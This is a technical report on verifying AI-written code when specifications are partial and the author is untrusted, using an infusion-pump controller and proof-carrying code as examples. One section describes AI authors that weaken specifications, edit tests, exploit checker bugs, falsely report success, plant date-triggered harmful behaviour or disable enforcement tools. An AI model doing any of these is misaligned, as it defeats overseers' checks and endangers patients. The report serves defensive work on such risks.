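# Verifying AI-written code when the specification is partial and the author is untrusted

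## What a program proof shows and what must still be trusted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what the program must and must not do. A test checks whether the program gives the expected results on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input within the specification's scope. Engineers have mostly reserved the method for systems whose failures are serious, such as cryptographic libraries, processors and medical devices, because proofs used to take experts months of work.

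AI systems can now write many of the proofs that verification requires, and they also write more code than people can read. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) presents verification as a way to handle that much code, since people need to review only the specification if a machine checks the code against it. A proof also holds no matter who wrote the program, which matters when the author is untrusted. In this report, an untrusted author is an AI system whose competence and aims nobody can vouch for, and the acceptor is the person or organisation that decides whether the code may run.

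Specifications are usually partial, which is a problem for the acceptor because a program can meet one and still be unwanted. How much this matters depends on exactly what a proof establishes and on who chose the program.

### Triples, invariants and verification conditions

The basic statement in program proof is the Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It is written {P} C {Q} and means that if condition P holds before program C starts, then condition Q holds when C finishes. The caller must ensure P, called the precondition, and the program then ensures Q, called the postcondition.

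*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) illustrates the idea with a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets r to x and q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. There is no precondition, and the postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot go through the passes one by one. It relies on an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each pass preserves it because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. When the loop stops, its test y ≤ r has failed, so r < y. This and the invariant give the postcondition.

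Hoare described this result as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. If y is 0, the loop never ends, yet the triple still holds because it concerns only runs that finish. Many current tools require a separate proof of termination. A program that does no division and just sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 also meets the postcondition, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. The postcondition doesn't relate x and y to the values they had at the start. This omission does little harm among colleagues, because no competent programmer asked for a division routine would submit such a program.

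To check a triple mechanically, a tool reduces it to verification conditions, which are logical formulas that contain no program code and whose truth implies the triple. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from the code of a post-quantum cryptographic standard. A function replaces x by its remainder on division by 3329, using two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction instead of a division. The precondition is that x is less than 2 × 3329. Three arithmetic facts remain to be proved: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result equals the remainder. The paper's tool proves all three automatically. The theorem guarantees nothing if x is 6658 or more, so the calling code must never pass such a value.

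### Two families of tools and their trusted base

In automated verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code, and the tool computes the verification conditions and passes them to a solver. SPARK has been used for safety-critical devices. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), for example, applies it to the T34 syringe driver, a pump that pushes a drug out of a syringe.

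Philipp traces how Verus verifies Rust programs. Verus translates the program through two intermediate languages into queries for a solver called z3, and it accepts a function if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no counterexample exists. Anyone could check a counterexample, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to check, so we must trust both the solver and the translation. Both are large pieces of software, and z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs, which can make it confirm something false. Philipp's project found wrong "unsatisfiable" results in z3 and three other solvers.

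In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model wrote the proof. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) argues that this makes it possible to use untrusted models, because misleading output fails to verify. Ho and colleagues left most of the proof work to AI agents in a Lean development of 237,000 lines that covers 16,700 lines of Rust. They do not have to trust the proofs, loop invariants or helper lemmas, since Lean checks all of them.

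They do have to trust other things. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) defines the trusted computing base as everything a system's correct operation relies on that lies outside the verification, and adds that no proof about a real artefact is ever complete in itself. For Ho and colleagues the list includes:

- the Rust compiler and the machine the code runs on;
- the two programs that translate Rust into Lean;
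- the Lean kernel, and two proof procedures that run as compiled code;
- the assumed behaviour of some library functions and processor instructions;
- the match between the formal specification and the published standard.

Timing leaks, through which an attacker might recover a secret key, fall outside their proof altogether.

The same pattern appears in hardware. *Granite* (2026) verifies a processor in Rocq, so the processor design no longer has to be trusted. The trusted base still includes the contract, the models of memory and the outside world, the Rocq kernel, and the printer that turns the verified circuit into a standard hardware language. Proof can remove components from the trusted base, but not the descriptions of what people want or how the world behaves.

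Small trusted parts also fail. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. Philipp found that swapping two exit calls in an earlier version of one of his verified checkers left the proof intact, but the altered checker printed "verified" every time it rejected something.

### The gap, with an infusion pump

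An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream, and in patient-controlled analgesia the patient can press a button for an extra dose of painkiller. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024) works from the published requirements of an open research design for such a pump, which include a constant background flow, extra doses for patient and clinician, maximum safe doses and a number of alarms. A much simpler controller is enough to show the problem. It delivers separate doses, each at a single moment, and its specification has one property:

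**P1: the pump delivers at most 10 units in any 60 minutes.**

More exactly, for every moment t, the doses delivered after t − 60 minutes and up to and including t add up to at most 10. Suppose the pump has delivered 3 units at 12:00 and 4 at 12:20, and at 12:40 the patient requests 5. Seven units already fall within the past hour, so the controller may answer with at most 3. At 13:00 exactly, the dose from 12:00 stops counting. (A slightly different wording would keep it in the sum for that one moment, and somebody has to decide.)

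Call the full record of one run, with all requests and doses and their times, a behaviour. Three sets of behaviours matter:

- B(C), the behaviours that program C can produce;
- S, the behaviours that the specification allows;
- I, the behaviours that the owner of the pump intends.

A proof establishes that B(C) ⊆ S, but the owner wants B(C) ⊆ I. The specification gap is S \ I, everything the specification allows and the owner does not want. A specification is partial when this gap is not empty, and a bad program can then pass verification. A specification can also forbid something the owner does want, which rules out useful programs.

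Three programs satisfy P1:

- *Trim* gives the patient the dose she requests, cut to whatever P1 still permits. At 12:40 it delivers 3 units.
- *Idle* never delivers anything. Its total in any hour is 0.
- *Surge* ignores the button and delivers 10 units at once, every hour on the hour. That makes 240 units a day that nobody requested.

All three programs can have a valid proof of P1, so checking the proofs more carefully will never tell them apart. The proof for Idle is the easiest to write, but only Trim is plausibly what the hospital had in mind. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) lists both underinfusion and overinfusion among the hazards of these pumps, so Idle is dangerous because it never delivers anything. Surge may harm a patient who can tolerate 10 units over an hour but not all at once.

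More properties would make S smaller, and real contracts for such pumps contain many, but the properties themselves can be wrong. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports on formal contracts for six components of a pump controller, one of which included a subtly incorrect requirement. A more fundamental problem is that no document fully states I. It is spread over clinicians' expectations, manuals and common sense, so no tool can compute S \ I. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats the step from what users intend to something a machine can check as a grand challenge for AI-written code. It cites an early result in which postconditions that language models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

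Gaps of this kind occur even in very short specifications. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows one that a language model wrote for a method that should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. For a lower-case letter, the postcondition requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into Q would pass. For other characters, it allows any result. The precondition also excludes valid inputs such as the plus sign, which widens the gap because the specification places no limit on what the program does with an input outside its precondition. The verifier checked the original method against this specification and reported no error. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model had to specify that the paired numbers have no common factor but wrote only that they are not both even, a condition that 3 and 6 meet despite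 sharing the factor 3.

### Judging by the worst program

Suppose a hospital gives P1 to an able and honest engineer and asks her for a pump controller. She will write something like Trim. She knows what a pump is for, has read the manual, and will probably ask whether a patient should get a partial dose or none when the full dose is too much. The proof only has to catch slips, such as code that counts the hour from the wrong minute. The hospital relies on her for everything that P1 leaves out, and it has reason to.

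Much of the early theory assumed this sort of author. Hoare counted it as an advantage of proofs that one can always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he wanted his axioms for programming languages to be strong enough for writing correct programs and weak enough to let implementers choose among a variety of efficient implementations.

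An untrusted author can choose any program the specification allows. If the acceptor knows only that a program meets P1, that program could be Surge and the evidence would be the same. The acceptor should therefore judge an untrusted author's proof by the most harmful program that the specification allows (the worst-program rule). The acceptor can reasonably average over the programs that an honest and able author is likely to write, but has no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the members of S when the author is untrusted. The relevant quantity is then the maximum harm over every program C for which B(C) ⊆ S. A good track record helps less than it seems to, because an author that behaved well only while little was at stake would have the same record.

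One could object that the rule, applied literally, would reject nearly everything. P1 concerns doses and doesn't address whether the controller erases the alarm log or sends patient data over a network, and no finite list of properties will cover every bad thing a program might do.

This is a fair point against treating the proof as the only evidence. But the maximum only has to cover programs that could do their harm where the code will run. A controller with no network connection can't send anything, and a separate device that caps the flow rate would stop Surge whatever its code contained. Sometimes ruling out Surge by reading fifty lines of code takes less work than formulating another property. So the rule allows other evidence, but it stops the acceptor from crediting the proof with good behaviour that came from assumptions about the author.

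### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is the classic method for accepting code from a stranger. Necula and Lee developed it at Carnegie Mellon University, and *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) tests it on packet filters. An operating system receives every packet from the network, but each application needs only some of them. The application therefore supplies a filter, a small routine that runs inside the operating system and accepts or rejects each packet. One stray write by the filter can corrupt the whole machine. The operating system is the acceptor, and the application is the untrusted author.

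The procedure has four steps.

1. The acceptor publishes a policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forward (so it has to finish), and must leave certain registers alone. The policy also fixes the precondition, the rules of proof, and the procedure that computes the verification conditions. The postcondition is simply "true", so the policy places no demand on the filter's answer.
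2. The author writes the filter in machine code, computes the formula that the policy requires for it, proves that formula, and sends code and proof together.
3. The acceptor takes the machine code out of the package and computes the formula again from that code, using its own procedure.
4. The acceptor checks that the supplied proof is a valid proof of this formula. If it is, the code runs, with no further checks while it runs.

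Safety depends on the third step. The procedure works backwards through the instructions, adding a requirement that the address is readable for each read and writable for each write, and covering both outcomes of each branch. For a filter that reads eight bytes at offset 8 of the packet and returns, the resulting formula is that the precondition implies that this address is readable for all register values and memory contents. The proof is short because the precondition guarantees that the packet's length is at least 64 and that every offset that is a multiple of 8 and smaller than that length is readable.

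If an attacker changes the 8 in the machine code to 4096 and leaves the proof alone, the acceptor's own calculation yields a formula about offset 4096, which the old proof does not match. The attacker can't construct a valid new proof either, because the precondition guarantees only 64 bytes. Necula and Lee note that tampering can escape detection only if the altered code still obeys the policy. They contrast this with a digital signature, which shows where code came from but not whether it is safe.

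The four filters in the experiment had between 8 and 47 instructions. Even on the hardware of the time, checking a proof took only 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds and was done once per filter. The usual alternative, interpreting each filter and checking it as it ran, was about ten times slower per packet. The checker was about five pages of C, and the filter's author did the hard work of finding the proof.

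The acceptor no longer needs to know anything about the author to check memory safety and termination, but the proof doesn't help with any other property. For example, one of the four filters should accept all Internet Protocol packets, but a filter that rejects every packet would also have passed. The operating system could tolerate even the worst program the policy allowed, because a useless filter mainly hurts the application that supplied it. A filter that accepts everything might pass on traffic meant for others, but the policy leaves that to other controls. With the pump, Idle or Surge would harm the patient, so the same technique with P1 as its policy gives the hospital much less.

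With proof-carrying code, the acceptor does not have to trust the program's author but must trust its own checking tools. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) pointed out that in one commercial system, the program that computes the formula to be proved had 23,000 lines of C, and that a bug there means the author proves and the acceptor checks the wrong formula. He proposed eliminating that program by defining the machine's instructions and the safety policy directly in logic and having the author prove safety from those definitions. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system of this kind with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines of code.

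Linux now lets users load small programs into the operating system through eBPF, a mechanism descended from the packet filter. A built-in analyser checks these programs and rejects some that are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes twice into an 800-byte buffer. The second write starts where the first ended and takes at most the remaining space. The analyser bounds the starting point and the length separately, each between 0 and 800, and concludes that the write may reach byte 1600.

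A recent extension, the eBPF Certificate Framework, lets the author supply a proof in such cases, and a checker inside Linux, about 5,000 lines of C, verifies it. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and the researchers showed that forged proofs could make it accept unsafe programs. Their replacement, Keel, comes with machine-checked proofs of its logic, memory safety and running time. It still relies on the part of Linux that formulates the condition to be proved, formal models of C and of bit arithmetic, assumptions about how Linux's internal functions behave, the printer that produces the C text, and the C compiler.

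### Three kinds of author, and what none of them may control

"Untrusted" covers authors with quite different failings, and they end up in different parts of the gap.

An author that makes honest mistakes isn't trying to defeat the check, so its errors are haphazard departures from the intended program. A proof of P1 rules out the errors that violate P1, and ordinary testing will find many of the others.

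An author may instead be trained or instructed to seek a passing result. It then gets the same reward for the easiest program in S as for any other, and for P1 that program is Idle. It is even easier to change what has to be proved. Philipp lists what such an agent might do: weaken the specification until it is trivial, insert an unproved assumption, edit the tests, exploit a bug in the checker, or report a success that no check supports. Researchers have already seen some of this behaviour.

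Finally, an author may plant harmful code because someone poisoned its training data or tampered with the model. This author can pick the most damaging behaviour in S \ I and hide it. Its controller might behave like Trim in every test, then switch to behaving like Surge on a particular date. Even then, a valid proof of P1 limits the harm, since the pump still cannot deliver more than 10 units in an hour.

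The acceptor can rarely tell which of these authors it is dealing with, and the same model may act like each of them at different times. Philipp requires his design to hold against an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing, though he does not assume targeted malice. That seems the right standard, and meeting it means keeping four things out of every author's reach.

- **The specification.** An author who can edit P1 can turn the 10 into 100.
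- **The libraries.** A formal version of P1 will refer to a function that adds up the doses of the past hour. If the author supplies that function and it always returns 0, every program satisfies P1, though not a word of P1 has changed.
- **The build settings.** *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) warns that different compiler flags, or another version of the compiler, could change what a C program means. A proof about one build does not automatically carry over to another.
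- **The checker.** This includes its version, its options and the report of its verdict. The acceptor has to run it, since a message from the author that the proof went through is only a claim.

Lean's documentation gives similar advice for what it calls high-risk scenarios, which include unaligned AI. The acceptor writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. The tool Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated area where it should not be able to affect anything else, and rechecks it outside. According to the documentation, if the check succeeds, the submission proves the same statement, uses only the axioms that the acceptor permitted, and has passed the kernel. Under the conditions in the copy of Comparator's instructions at Ecosyste.ms, the untrusted party may control only the solution file, and the acceptor must not have compiled that file beforehand,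 because compiling it could have altered the statement.

These boundaries may be harder to secure than the proofs. When Philipp attacked his own system with planted defects, none got past the verified checkers, but he found and fixed six holes in the tools that enforce the agents' rules. Those tools still run under the same operating-system account as the agents, and he concedes that an agent could deliberately switch them off. A separate account or machine for the specification and the checker would be an obvious improvement.

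Freezing a specification protects its integrity, but as Philipp points out, a wrong specification can be frozen too. Putting P1 in a file that no author can edit leaves the 10 unchanged, and Surge still passes.

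## Choosing which safety properties to prove

P1 accepts both Idle and Surge, so the hospital has to prove something more. Properties range from those that need almost no knowledge of what a program is for to those that describe it almost completely. The least demanding take little effort to prove and apply to nearly any code, but they leave a hostile author most of its options. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, arranges such properties in levels. The lowest level requires only that code stay within the SPARK language. The next levels add correct data flow, the absence of run-time errors and key integrity properties, and the top level is a proof of everything the program should do.

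### Run-time errors

Run-time errors include dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, and computing a number too large for its type. No program should do these things, whatever its purpose, so the tool can write the conditions itself. For the statement `a[i] := x / y`, it must prove that i lies within the array, that y is not 0, and that the result fits the element type. AdaCore's *Silver Level* adds that SPARK code at this level never reads uninitialised variables and that its functions never loop forever.

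A proof that code never reads past the end of a buffer is worth having. The Heartbleed bug in the OpenSSL library was such a read, and de Moura notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that it survived two years of code review.

A program proved free of run-time errors can still compute the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, most of it proved only to be free of run-time errors. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had to derive each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, but it swapped two of them. Every proof still passed. The opening handshake also succeeded because it doesn't use the derived keys, so the fault appeared only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The agent made this error by accident,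 but a hostile author could make the keys predictable while every packet still decrypted correctly.

### Bounds and invariants

P1 is a numeric bound, and proving it requires one fact about the world, the number 10. AdaCore's *Gold Level* covers such bounds and other invariants, such as limits on which state transitions a device may make. Automated verifiers handle many of these properties well. For example, a programmer can declare a type whose values must lie between 0 and 10, and the verifier then checks every assignment to a variable of that type.

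A second bound deals with Surge. Here, request(t) is the amount requested at moment t and dose(t) is the amount delivered, and each is 0 if there is none.

**P2: the pump never delivers more than the patient requested, so dose(t) ≤ request(t) at every moment t.**

Surge violates P2 because it delivers 10 units when nobody has requested any. Trim satisfies P2, but so do Idle and a controller that halves every dose, because an upper bound doesn't rule out delivering too little. P2 would also be wrong for the research pump whose requirements include a constant background flow that nobody requests.

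A contract that looks complete can still allow incorrect code. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. Its contract requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. If the function may change the list, and the contract refers to the list after the function runs, the code's author can satisfy it by setting every element to 0 and returning 0.

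### What the code must leave unchanged

A frame condition closes that hole by stating what the code may change. In Dafny, a `modifies` clause lists the objects a method may alter, and a method without one cannot alter any existing object. Dafny's reference manual classifies these clauses as part of the specification, along with preconditions and postconditions.

SPARK has similar annotations. Here is an example from IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), adapted to a pump that stores each dose in a log:

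```
procedure Store (Log : in out Dose_Log; Slot : in Positive)
  with Global  => (Input => Dose),            -- may read Dose, no other global
       Depends => (Log => (Log, Slot, Dose)), -- what may affect the new Log
       Pre     => Slot in Log'Range,
       Post    => Log (Slot) = Dose;
```

The annotations stop the procedure from touching any other global variable, such as the dose limit. They don't protect the rest of the log. A procedure that set the first entry to 0 and then stored the new dose would pass, and a controller that adds up the log to enforce P1 would then forget a dose and deliver too much. One more postcondition prevents this:

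```
(for all J in Log'Range =>
   (if J /= Slot then Log (J) = Log'Old (J)))
```

### Permitted effects

Frame conditions concern the program's own memory, but programs also open files, send data and start other programs. An acceptor can often say which of these actions a program needs without knowing much about how it works. For example, a simple pump controller needs access only to the button, the clock, the motor and the log.

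A rule about effects may depend on their order. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run satisfies this rule if it has no steps i < j where step i reads a file and step j writes to the network.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala 3's type system to enforce limits on effects. Code can open a file only if it holds a capability, an ordinary program value that grants access. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use, and it rejects code that uses one it wasn't given or keeps one longer than permitted. It also bans language features that would let code hide a capability, such as unchecked type conversions. The researchers assume that the model writing the code may be cooperating fully with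 an attacker.

An author with permission to write to the log can still write false entries. If the code may start an outside program, the compiler can't control what that program does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

### Information flow

Suppose the pump sends a status message over the hospital network, and the message must not reveal whether the patient has pressed the button. The hospital then needs noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. For a program that makes no random choices, the condition is:

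for all runs s and t in B(C), if s and t have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

This property compares two runs, and no postcondition about single runs can replace it. Let h be 1 if the patient has pressed the button and 0 if not, and let m be the message, also 0 or 1. The pair (h, m) represents a run.

- A program that always sends 0 has the runs (0, 0) and (1, 0).
- A program that always sends 1 has the runs (0, 1) and (1, 1).
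- A program that sends h itself has the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The two programs that send a constant message reveal nothing, so a fair specification should accept both. Its set S of allowed runs must then contain all four runs, so it also accepts the program that sends h. The hospital could stop the leak by requiring m = 0, but that would also reject a harmless program, and for a longer message somebody would have to specify the entire text.

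Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this sort hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed programs, each represented by its set of runs. The usual test, B(C) ⊆ S, can therefore give the wrong answer. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Every run of a program that always outputs the secret bit is also a run of this system, yet that program reveals the secret. An untrusted author can exploit any choice a specification leaves open in the same way. If a protocol calls for an arbitrary number in each message, the author can put part of a key there.

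Ordinary verifiers can still prove many such requirements by self-composition. The tool joins the program to a copy of itself with all variables renamed, so that one run of the combined program represents two runs of the original. It then assumes that the two copies' public variables agree at the start and proves that they agree at the end, whatever the secret variables hold. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics that express comparisons between runs directly.

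A type system can do the job with less effort, though it also rejects some harmless programs. Odersky and colleagues put secret text in a wrapper that lets code work on it only through functions without side effects:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)     // accepted; the result is also secret
secret.map(s => f.write(s))   // rejected: the function uses the file f
```

They tested this with two models, running 131 trials on each. Some trials combined ordinary tasks with planted malicious instructions, and others asked for the secrets outright. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The test covered only the text of the output, and the researchers say that an agent could still leak a bit of information by taking longer over some secrets than others. Philipp used measurement tools to check his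 cryptographic code for timing differences, but he has no proof that there are none.

### Termination and progress

Idle satisfies P1 and P2 because both are pure safety properties. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard account of what such properties leave out. They treat a run σ as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some definite point, after which no continuation β can repair it. With σᵢ for the first i states of σ:

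σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that satisfies it:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

P1 is a safety property because once the pump has delivered an eleventh unit within an hour, nothing later can undo the violation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because an answer can always still come. A program that stops immediately satisfies any safety property that forbids only things the program might do.

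Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A Hoare triple is a safety property that concerns only runs that finish. Total correctness also requires termination, which is a liveness property.

To prove that a loop terminates, we need a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. In Hoare's division program, the remainder r is such a quantity, provided that y > 0. In Dafny, this quantity is written in a `decreases` clause, though Dafny can often infer it. *Specifications*, a guide to Dafny's annotations, explains that the author can also write `decreases *`, which makes Dafny skip the termination proof. An acceptor who cares about termination should search for that clause.

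A pump that responds after a year still satisfies "eventually", which is little help to a patient in pain. It is more useful to require the pump to deliver a dose or display a refusal within two seconds of every request. This is a safety property again, because a missed deadline is a definite event, and a program that stops immediately violates it. A version of Idle that refuses every request within two seconds would still satisfy it. To exclude that program too, the hospital has to specify when the patient should get a dose and how large it should be.

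### Equivalence to a reference program

The most direct way to specify the right answer is to write a simple program that computes it and require the real program to agree. de Moura, who works on Lean, recommends this shortcut, in which a slow but obviously correct program serves as the specification of a fast one. The condition to prove is fast(x) = reference(x) for every input x. The proof may need a proof assistant, but automated verifiers can handle simpler cases.

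For the pump, the reference takes two lines:

```
remaining := 10 - (units delivered in the past 60 minutes)
dose      := min(request, remaining)
```

**P3: the pump delivers the smaller of the request and what remains under the limit, so dose(t) = min(request(t), remaining(t)) at every moment t.**

The doses in "remaining" are those delivered after t − 60 minutes and before t. At 12:40 in the earlier example, a request for 5 must yield exactly 3. Idle fails because it delivers 0, and Surge fails whenever nobody has requested anything. If requests are never negative, P3 implies P1 and P2 and determines every dose the pump may deliver. If an author uses a running total instead of adding up the log each time, the proof must show that this doesn't change any dose.

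P3 constrains only doses. A controller that satisfies it could still erase its alarm records or reveal the patient's requests, so the hospital still needs the frame conditions and the limits on effects. Any mistake in the reference also becomes a requirement. P3 also settles how to handle partial doses, which is a medical question.

People disagree about how far the method extends. De Moura thinks that writing a specification is not always easy, but easier than writing the optimised program. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a complete specification is often harder and longer to write than the application. Each seems right about a different kind of software. Philipp proved that code matched a mathematical model for standard hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange function, whose mathematics was simple enough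 to model. He had no such proof covering the whole of any protocol or post-quantum scheme in his collection. He adds that no proof condition expresses whether a user interface is smooth.

A property can seem as strong as equivalence to a reference implementation but be much weaker. De Moura describes how an AI agent, with little guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so an author who supplies both functions could satisfy it with two that return their input unchanged. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which those two functions would presumably fail.

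### Preconditions that empty a proof

All of these properties can lose most of their force through a precondition. Take this contract for the pump, where `Delivered` means the units delivered in the past hour:

```
procedure Deliver (Request : in Units)
  with Pre  => Delivered + Request <= 10,
       Post => Delivered <= 10;
```

A procedure that delivers whatever the patient requests satisfies the specification. At 12:40, the patient has already received 7 units and requests 5 more. The precondition is then false, so the proof guarantees nothing in the situation where the patient needs P1.

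This is less dangerous within a verified program, because the tool checks the precondition wherever verified code calls the procedure. But here the request comes from a patient pressing a button, so the tool can't check the precondition. Procedures that take input from outside should therefore work for every input, or test the input and refuse what they can't handle.

In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, so any program satisfies the contract. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses an automatic probe to detect contracts that hold vacuously in this way. A precondition that some input satisfies can be almost as bad. For example, if P3 applies only when the request is 0, Idle satisfies P3.

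Assumptions about the environment work the same way. P1 counts minutes, so its proof assumes the clock doesn't run fast. If it does, old doses drop out of the sum too early and the patient can get more than 10 units in a real hour.

The zlib theorem shows that an author can add a restrictive precondition without bad intent. It covers only inputs smaller than about a billion bytes, and according to de Moura, the AI chose that bound because it was enough to complete the proof. The limit does little harm there, but an author who is allowed to choose the preconditions can easily avoid a difficult proof by excluding the hard cases.

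### Who writes the properties

A clinician knows underinfusion is dangerous and would probably object to Idle at once. She is less likely to mention that the log must keep its old entries, or to decide what happens at exactly 13:00, because people don't usually spell out such things to one another.

A verification engineer will ask about the log and the boundary, and will notice a precondition that assumes too much. But an engineer working alone may settle medical questions, such as whether to give a reduced dose or none, without realising that they are medical. More generally, De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device encodes values as well as logic. The engineer may also be tempted to specify what the tools can prove easily.

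AI models draft properties quickly, but they tend to write conditions that are true and weak. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) discusses a function that should return the largest prime factor of a number. An earlier method, which prompted models only for postconditions, produced one that requires the result to divide the number and to have no smaller divisor apart from 1. This postcondition doesn't require the result to be the largest prime factor, and it also accepts 1, so a function that always returns 1 would pass. When Richter and Wehrheim asked models for preconditions as well, verifiers raised fewer false alarms on correct code, and the preconditions generally matched what the developers had intended.

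Having a person confirm the draft helps, but errors can still get through. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that even experts may overlook subtle errors of meaning. A reviewer also tends to check the conditions on the page and miss those that were left out. In Philipp's project, the agents wrote most of the specifications and he reviewed them. An encoding routine that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme still passed every proof. He found the error when he ran the standard tests for the larger versions.

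The hospital should therefore have its own clinician and engineer write the properties that guard against the worst harms. It can accept additional postconditions from an AI at little risk, because adding a postcondition can only remove programs from the set that the specification allows. A bad one can at worst exclude good programs. The hospital should be much more suspicious of preconditions and of definitions such as "units delivered in the past hour", because a change to either can make the specification allow Surge again.

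## Testing whether the specification is too weak

A reviewer can approve a two-line specification without noticing that a useless program satisfies it. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and had them write matching programs with proofs. The specification in task LC0033 should have required the program to sort a list of integers and remove duplicates. One model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof that it met the specification.

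With l for the input list, the specification requires:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1))
∧ List.Sorted Int.le result
```

The symbol ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false, and `result.count x` is the number of times x occurs in the result. If the result is empty, the left side is false for every integer x because the empty list has no members. The right side is also false, whatever l contains, because it requires x to occur exactly once in the result. The first line therefore holds for every x. The second line holds because an empty list counts as sorted.

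Whoever wrote the formula probably added the count to rule out duplicates, which it does. But because the count is on the right of ↔, the formula also allows a program to omit any member of l. If 5 is in l but missing from the result, its count is 0, so both sides of ↔ are false and the formula holds. The specification therefore accepts any sorted list without duplicates whose members all come from l. The task file's example, [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], contains six different numbers. A program may keep or drop each of them, so the specification allows 2⁶ = 64 results for this input, only one of which is correct.

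The repair is to state the two requirements separately:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l)
∧ (∀ x, x ∈ result → result.count x = 1)
∧ List.Sorted Int.le result
```

An empty result now violates the first line unless l is empty, and every input has exactly one acceptable result.

The faulty formula came from *CLEVER*, a curated set of 161 Lean problems. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the set partly to avoid specifications with vacuous solutions, so the fault wasn't due to carelessness.

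### How often it happens

Bursuc and colleagues checked some of their results by hand. For each combination of language and data source, they picked five successful outputs at random. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were bad translations from a different language. (In one Verus translation from the benchmark, the test for valid input always returns true, and the function that splits text into lines always returns the single word "dummy".)

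They do not give the total, but the benchmark has 25 such combinations, so they read at most 125 outputs, and 9% of that is about 11. For a simple random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 15%. But a source with 58 tasks contributed as many outputs as one with 4,006, so this was not a simple random sample. It also contained only successes, where weak specifications are probably over-represented because they are easier to satisfy. Five outputs are also too few to judge any one source. If a fifth of a source's specifications were weak, a sample of five would miss all of the weak ones about a third of the time. The audit supports the claim that weak specifications turn up regularly among verified programs, but it does not establish a precise rate or a ranking of languages.

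Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, replaced reading with a mechanical test. For an input x that satisfies the precondition, let A(x) be the set of outputs y that the postcondition Q allows:

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

The paper calls a specification strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every valid x, and weak if A(x) has more than one member for some valid x. LC0033 is weak because A(x) has 64 members for the example above.

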